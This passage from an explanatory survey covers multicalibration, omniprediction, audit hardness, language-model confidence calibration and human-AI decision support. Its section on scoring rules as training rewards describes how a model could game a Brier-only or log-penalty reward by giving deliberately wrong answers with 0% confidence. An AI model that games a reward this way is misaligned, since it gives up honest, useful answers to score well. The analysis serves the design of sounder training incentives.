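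The construction needs a computationally hard problem. One version uses the problem of counting k-cliques, which are sets of k points in a network that are all linked to each other. If counting them in a network of n points takes time that grows like n to a power proportional to k, then no predictor that runs much faster than that can pass at ε = 1/(100k).

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which had been one major reason to believe this assumption. ETH held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster algorithm that also counts the solutions, so the counting version of the hypothesis fails too. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the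 blog Computational Complexity, that ETH had implied that even finding a k-clique takes time of the assumed kind. He adds that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false.

The clique assumption therefore remains plausible but has less support. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, reports that the new algorithms are not known to speed up the general case of a related problem, k×k Clique, in which the task is to find a clique with one point from each row of a square grid. Stefan Szeider has proposed a separate hypothesis that this problem is hard, which would again imply the old bound for finding k-cliques. Anyone who can count cliques can tell whether one exists, so the bound would extend to counting. However, Szeider's hypothesis covers only deterministic algorithms, and the theorem of Dwork and colleagues also needs hardness for randomised ones.

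Another substitute for ETH is the older Satisfiability Hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that it preserves many ETH-based bounds with slightly smaller exponents, but it gives a weaker result for k×k Clique than Szeider's hypothesis does.

Dwork and colleagues have a second lower bound, which the refutation does not affect. It assumes BPP ≠ PSPACE, meaning that some problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory has no fast randomised algorithm. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time predictor can pass certain polynomial-time tests with oracle access. The assumption is milder, but the result is weaker because it holds only for a much smaller ε and for a population of cases that may take exponential time to sample.

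Dwork and colleagues conclude from the gap between the levels that courts using risk tools should at least give auditors query access. An auditor who can query a tool can run much stronger tests than one who sees only its past predictions.

### Decisions and omniprediction

Plain calibration gives a guarantee to people who know only the forecast. Multicalibration extends it to people who also know that the case belongs to some group in the collection. The umbrella calculation then applies inside the group, so knowing the group does not improve the decision. Knowing that the case belongs to two groups at once may still improve it. In the example, someone betting at even odds against the constant forecast of 0.5 gains nothing from knowing only the clinic or only the age band, but wins 80% of the time when they know both.

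Gopalan and colleagues introduced a related guarantee, omniprediction, in 2022. Users with different losses would normally each want a model trained for their own loss. An omnipredictor provides one set of predictions that works for a whole family of losses. Each user converts the prediction into an action by a simple rule and does nearly as well as with the best model in a benchmark class, even if the best model is different for every loss. They proved that multicalibration for a suitable collection guarantees omniprediction.

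Less is enough too. For proper losses, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, cite the bound

omniprediction error ≤ multiaccuracy error + ECE

where the benchmark models and the losses together determine the groups (or, more generally, the weightings of cases) for multiaccuracy. The combination on the right is called calibrated multiaccuracy, and it is weaker than multicalibration. Suppose half of clinic A's patients and half of clinic B's get a forecast of 0.4 and the rest get 0.6. In A the true rates are 0.6 and 0.4, the wrong way round, and in B they are 0.2 and 0.8. If the clinics are the same size, the forecasts are calibrated overall and right on average in each clinic, but backwards in A.

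### Predicting a model's own loss

Every probability forecast comes with an estimate of its own error. A model that predicts p implies an expected squared error of p(1−p). Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, ask when a second model could estimate the error better. If the true rate is r, the real expected error differs from the implied one by

(r − p)(1 − 2p)

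For example, a prediction of 0.8 implies an expected squared error of 0.16, but if the true rate is 0.6, it is actually 0.28. If a second model can identify such cases, they form a group on which the first model is miscalibrated. Gollakota and colleagues prove that any second model that improves on the implied error estimate reveals a multicalibration failure, and that any such failure can be used to build a better error estimator, with one exception.

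The exception is a prediction of 1/2, where the factor 1 − 2p is zero and the squared error is 0.25 whatever the outcome. In the four-cell example, the constant predictor's estimate of its own loss is exactly right even though its prediction is off by 0.3 in every cell, so this method would never detect the error. Gollakota and colleagues suggest repeating the check with several proper losses that miss errors at different predictions.

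The equivalence gives auditors an easy method, because they can fit the second model with ordinary regression software. In experiments with several types of model, Gollakota and colleagues found that the second model's advantage grew with the first model's multicalibration error and was larger in subgroups with worse calibration. The equivalence also shows where outside information helps. A hospital that buys an X-ray model may have doctors' notes that the developer never saw. The model could be multicalibrated for every group defined by the images and still be miscalibrated for simple groups defined by the notes.

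### How much data multicalibration needs

Plain calibration to within an error ε takes about ε⁻² cases, since a learner can estimate the base rate and always predict it. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (April 2026) proves that multicalibration takes about ε⁻³ cases, where ε is the largest ECE of any group after weighting each group's ECE by its size. Earlier methods needed between ε⁻³ and ε⁻¹⁰.

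The extra factor arises when the collection of groups forces the learner to estimate many rates separately. In the hard example, the cases fall into roughly 1/ε types with steadily rising true rates, and the groups are chosen so that any multicalibrated predictor must get nearly all the rates right. Estimating one rate to within ε takes about ε⁻² cases, so estimating nearly all of them takes about ε⁻³. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, the extra factor disappears, because the learner can divide the population into cells by group membership and estimate each cell's rate. This is easy with two clinics and two age bands, but 20 overlapping groups can produce about a million cells.

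The April method produces a randomised predictor, so two identical patients may get different scores. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, object that this makes audits harder and fits poorly with the aim of trustworthy predictions. But fixing the random choices in advance can destroy calibration. Suppose one type of case is always negative and another, equally common, is always positive. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if it scores the first type 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 with probability 1/3, and swaps these probabilities for the second type. If each type must always get just one of those two scores, the ECE is at least 1/6.

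Noarov and Roth solved the problem in June by narrowing the range of permitted predictions for types that appear often in the data. This leaves little randomness in the predictions for those types, where removing it would do harm. Their predictor is a fixed function and still needs only about ε⁻³ cases. With about ε⁻² cases, they also achieved outcome indistinguishability for a given finite list of tests, and omniprediction.

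*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) showed that calibrated multiaccuracy falls in between. Unlike multicalibration, it becomes harder to achieve if the predictor has to be a fixed function. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors, so the last column is useful only for comparison.

| Guarantee | Cases needed | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
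| Omniprediction | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised | ε^(−5/2) | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed | ε^(−8/3) | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration | ε⁻³ | 1,000,000 |

The April and June methods go through the groups one by one, which is impossible for very large collections. Okoroafor's October method uses a search routine that takes cases with numerical weights and returns the best-matching group. It needs about d/ε³ cases, where d measures the richness of the collection, compared with ε⁻³ + d/ε² for a learner that can list the groups. Okoroafor proved that, for sufficiently rich collections, no method limited to a reasonable number of such searches can do better.

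Checking a given predictor for multicalibration can be harder than learning a multicalibrated predictor. Okoroafor proved that for some collections, even approximating a predictor's multicalibration error is NP-hard, although the search routine is fast and learning is therefore feasible. This is a problem for regulators, who usually have to judge models they did not train.

### Small groups and biased data

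The guarantee covers only groups that are in the collection and above a minimum size. Lowering that minimum requires more data and computing time, so people in the smallest groups get the least protection. Extending the guarantee to every possible group would require perfect predictions, which no finite sample can support.

Multicalibration is also limited by the data recorded about each person. In the lender example, if the files show only that applicants belong to the disadvantaged group, predicting the group average for all of them is multicalibrated for every group that the files can define, so multicalibration does not help the creditworthy applicants. Even detailed data may reflect past injustice. If discrimination has kept a group's salaries low and made its members less able to repay, a multicalibrated predictor will accurately reproduce their lower repayment rates. Hébert-Johnson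 and colleagues accept that some decisions may then call for deliberate correction in the group's favour, which multicalibration does not provide.

In other cases such a correction would do harm. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and a genetic test that lowered their predicted risk to equalise error rates would mislead them. Multicalibration would keep the higher predicted risk but also require the testing company to predict accurately within the Ashkenazi population, instead of giving everyone in it the same prediction.

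## Experiments on language models and on people who use their confidence

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models answer six sets of questions and state how likely each answer was to be right (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*). They had registered their analysis in advance. Five of the models reason in writing before they answer (GPT-o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4). The other six are chat models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

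The models were overconfident on logic problems from the LSAT, a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and SAT reading questions, which were much easier for them, all but the smallest Llama model were underconfident. A model that always stated 80% confidence would also be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, so we can learn little from this pattern alone. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could vary without changing the task. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US life tables give the real probability.

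For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average and the real figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% and the real figure was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the wider margin, but only about half as much as it should have. People show the same "hard-easy effect". The effect was much weaker in the reasoning models, which had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, against 0.150 for the chat models.

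### Models from late 2026

All 11 of those models date from 2025 or earlier. Several studies have since measured newer ones on very different tasks:

- *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) covers telling real portraits from generated ones.
- *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers question answering by AI agents.
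- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, used open problems in mathematics.
- Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, used medical exam questions and difficult diagnoses.
- Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, had models look for errors in 9,852 texts.
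- Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models to name the person who wrote a text.

| Model | Task | Confidence minus accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Generated portraits | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Agent question answering | about +16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | +51 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Rheumatology exam | −5 to −6 |
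| GPT-6 Luna | Finding errors in texts | +18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Naming an author | +3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Naming an author | +6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Naming an author | −10 |

The newer models are not uniformly overconfident, and the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy on one task is a poor predictor of the gap on another. The hard-easy effect is not universal either. Fable 5.2 was underconfident on a hard task, naming the right author 27.0% of the time with an average stated confidence of 17.5%. When it stated 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. These average gaps are also a weaker check than calibration, since overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others.

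The gap between forecasts and results was largest for the conjectures. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Khaitan and colleagues removed 13 that were already solved or badly posed. The model's forecasts implied that it would resolve about 54 of the other 87, but it resolved 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. When the forecasts are sorted into the study's five bands, Murphy's decomposition gives an uncertainty of about 0.09, a resolution of 0.01 and a reliability of 0.27, so most of the score comes from miscalibration.

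The forecasts were still useful for choosing problems. The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. The way it chose the list also made some overconfidence likely, because the problems a model rates easiest will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

Madrid-García and colleagues show that a confidence threshold can become less reliable when the task changes. They tested Jev, a decision model, meaning a language model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. On 172 exam questions, Jev's average confidence was within two percentage points of its accuracy, and 98.5% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right. On 52 diagnostic cases, it was overconfident by 16 points, and only 11 of the 13 answers above the same threshold were right. Thirteen answers are too few to estimate that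 rate precisely, but overall accuracy clearly fell, from over 90% on the exam questions to 50% on the diagnostic cases.

### Languages and styles of reasoning

Two studies from late 2026 looked for groups of answers on which models are miscalibrated. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight decision models, built on versions of Gemma and Qwen, on the same questions in 14 languages. In English, the models' average confidence was within half a point of their accuracy. Outside English, accuracy was 3.5 points lower on average, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower.

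Suppose an application accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. If its developer sets the threshold so that 95% of accepted answers are right in English, only 90.0% are right in Tamil, which is double the error rate. Du and colleagues found that 500 labelled examples per language were enough to set new thresholds that brought accuracy back to about 95%. But only 60% of answers in Tamil passed the new thresholds, compared with 85% in English, partly because the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil.

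The true gap may be larger, because a language model had translated about a fifth of the non-English questions, and accuracy on those fell by only 0.6 points. When Du and colleagues tested models on human and machine translations of the same questions, the models did better on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons.

Some groups are harder for a developer to identify than the language a question is in. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using a separate predictor that estimated whether each answer was right. They had already multicalibrated this predictor by topic. Among computer-security answers with 70–80% confidence, it looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But only 50.0% of these answers were right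 when Qwen's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest, even though the average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

These figures imply that about 39% of the answers in the band came after several options had been weighed. The grouping loss in the band is therefore at least 0.039, or roughly a fifth of the band's Brier score.

Fedorova and colleagues had another language model label each piece of reasoning, for example by whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, and used these labels along with topics as groups for multicalibration. Compared with using topics alone, this lowered the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% on four question-answering benchmarks and left calibration by topic about the same. The labels only have to correlate with the predictor's errors, so the written reasoning need not be a faithful account of how the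 model reached its answer.

Earlier tests of multicalibration had mixed results. In 2024, Detommaso and colleagues introduced multicalibration of hallucination scores, and Hansen and colleagues found that models with good overall calibration often gain little from multicalibration. Liu and Wu applied it in 2025 to single claims within long answers.

### Scoring rules as training rewards

All these corrections leave the language model itself unchanged. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to state better confidence. Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This doesn't penalize wild guesses or reward the model for indicating that it is guessing. The Brier score alone is no substitute, because a model can get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers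 with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues combined the two, paying 1 for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty in every case. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The Brier score is strictly proper, so the model does best to state p, and its expected reward is

p − [p(1−p)² + (1−p)p²] = p − p(1−p) = p²

With the Brier penalty, an honest model's expected reward rises with p, the probability that its answer is right, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. With the logarithmic penalty, its expected reward is p + p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p), which does not always rise with p.

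| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, Brier penalty | Expected reward, logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state 0%. A larger reward for right answers lowers this threshold but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty is unbounded. With a bounded proper score, a large enough reward always removes the incentive to give a wrong answer. For the Brier penalty, a reward of 1 is just enough. If a right answer earned only 0.5, the expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right would be p² − 0.5p, which is negative for every p between 0 and 0.5.

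Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. These questions require facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both from two thirds of the questions so that the model often could not be sure of the answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

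| | Reward for correctness only | With Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, ECE | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, Brier score | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Other sets, accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other sets, ECE | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other sets, Brier score | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness had an ECE equal to its error rate, as it would if it always stated 100% confidence. On the other sets, this training made calibration worse than in the original model, whose ECE was 0.40. The Brier penalty fixed calibration almost completely on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. It also helped on the unfamiliar questions, but the ECE there was still large, at 0.21.

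Most of the gain came from a lower reliability term, not higher resolution. A model that was right 62.1% of the time on HotpotQA and always stated 62.1% would have a Brier score of 0.235, so the trained model's 0.21 is only slightly better. A separate classifier, trained to judge the ordinary model's answers, did nearly as well on HotpotQA (0.22) but worse on the other datasets (0.27).

A lower Brier score also does not guarantee better decisions about which answers a person should check. Dey and colleagues found this when they compared ways of repairing confidence across several language models and benchmarks. If a reviewer has time to check only the 100 least confident of 1,000 answers, a remapping that keeps the answers in the same order selects the same 100, however much it lowers the Brier score. In an extreme case reported in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question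 Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), the model Jais had a low ECE after recalibration but stated almost the same confidence for every question. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 58–60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Users with knowledge of their own

The guarantee for people who know only the forecast does not cover doctors, who have usually seen the patient. Suppose a doctor has a hunch either that an illness is unlikely or that it is likely, an AI system estimates the probability at 40% or 60%, and the four combinations are equally common. The table shows how many patients are ill in each combination.

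| Doctor's hunch | AI says 40% | AI says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 70% | 20% |
| Likely | 10% | 100% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of patients are ill when it gives a 40% chance of illness and 60% are ill when it gives a 60% chance. The doctor's hunch is informative too, because 55% of patients are ill when the doctor thinks illness likely and 45% when the doctor thinks it unlikely. The best policy is to diagnose the illness only in the 70% and 100% cells, and it is right 85% of the time. But this policy requires a doctor who thinks the illness unlikely to diagnose it when the AI gives a 40% chance and rule it out when the AI gives a 60% chance.

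Hardly anyone would find that rule. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational user never becomes less willing to act when their own confidence or the AI's goes up. The best rule that fits this assumption diagnoses the illness only if the doctor thinks it likely and the AI gives a probability of 60%. This rule is right 75% of the time. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that infinitely many situations like this exist. They can arise even when the AI gives the exact probability based on all the information it has, because the user may have other information.

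Their remedy is to multicalibrate the AI's confidence on groups defined by the user's own confidence. In the example, the AI would say 70% or 20% when the doctor's hunch is "unlikely", and 10% or 100% when it is "likely". A stated 70% then means a 70% chance whatever the hunch, so the doctor can follow the AI's number and be right 85% of the time. In general, if each stated value matches the outcome rate at every level of the user's confidence, a higher value always means a higher chance, and a rational user can reach the best decisions that the two confidences allow. If the match is only approximate, the loss is at most proportional to the tolerance.

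The groups do not overlap, so ordinary recalibration within each one is enough. But the system must collect the user's confidence before it shows its own, which decision-support systems typically do not do.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the problem in existing data from 471 people who had classified paintings, sarcastic comments, photos of cities and census records with an AI's help. The higher the AI's confidence, the more people raised their own, as the theory assumes. People with AI help did better than the AI alone only on the city photos, where their confidence and the AI's conflicted least. The four tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

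In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) followed up with an experiment on 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black, and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. Each point was worth £0.12. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design, because each confidence value was used equally often for two piles, one with a higher share of red cards than that value and one with a share lower by the same amount.

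The experimenters varied how well players' confidence fitted the AI's by choosing which cards the players saw. The alignment error is the largest drop in the real chance of red between two cases where neither the player's confidence nor the AI's falls. In one group, the cards shown leaned towards the AI's figure, so players saw too few red cards in the piles with more red than the AI stated. A second group saw cards that leaned the other way, and a third saw a fair sample. A fourth group saw cards chosen as in the first, but the experimenters had multicalibrated the AI's confidence on players' confidence, using data from 302 other participants.

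| Cards shown | AI confidence | Alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards the AI's figure | Calibrated | 0.20 |
| Leaning away from it | Calibrated | 0.10 |
| Fair sample | Calibrated | 0.06 |
| Leaning towards the AI's original figure | Multicalibrated | 0.12 |

Players whose first guess was not the pile's majority colour switched to that colour at least 15 percentage points more often in the second and third groups than in the first. Multicalibration raised the share of final guesses that were for the majority colour by only about 2 points. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was right and weak when it was wrong.

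The 2-point gain is a better guide than the 15-point difference to what an AI developer could achieve. The first three groups saw different cards, so that difference reflects a change in the players' own evidence, which a developer cannot control. The theory also explains little of it, because the best rule available to a rational player was almost equally accurate in every group. Multicalibration removed less than half of the alignment error, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect with finer bins or more data.

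In a card game, the experimenters know the true probability in every round, so they can tell a good guess from a lucky one. They can also assign people to groups at random, which the earlier data did not allow. But the players' knowledge consisted of 21 visible cards, and they learned the result after every round. A doctor's knowledge is much harder to quantify, and the outcome may take years to appear. The AI in the game also gave only a percentage, whereas a language model usually gives reasons for its answer, and those reasons may persuade people regardless of the confidence it states.
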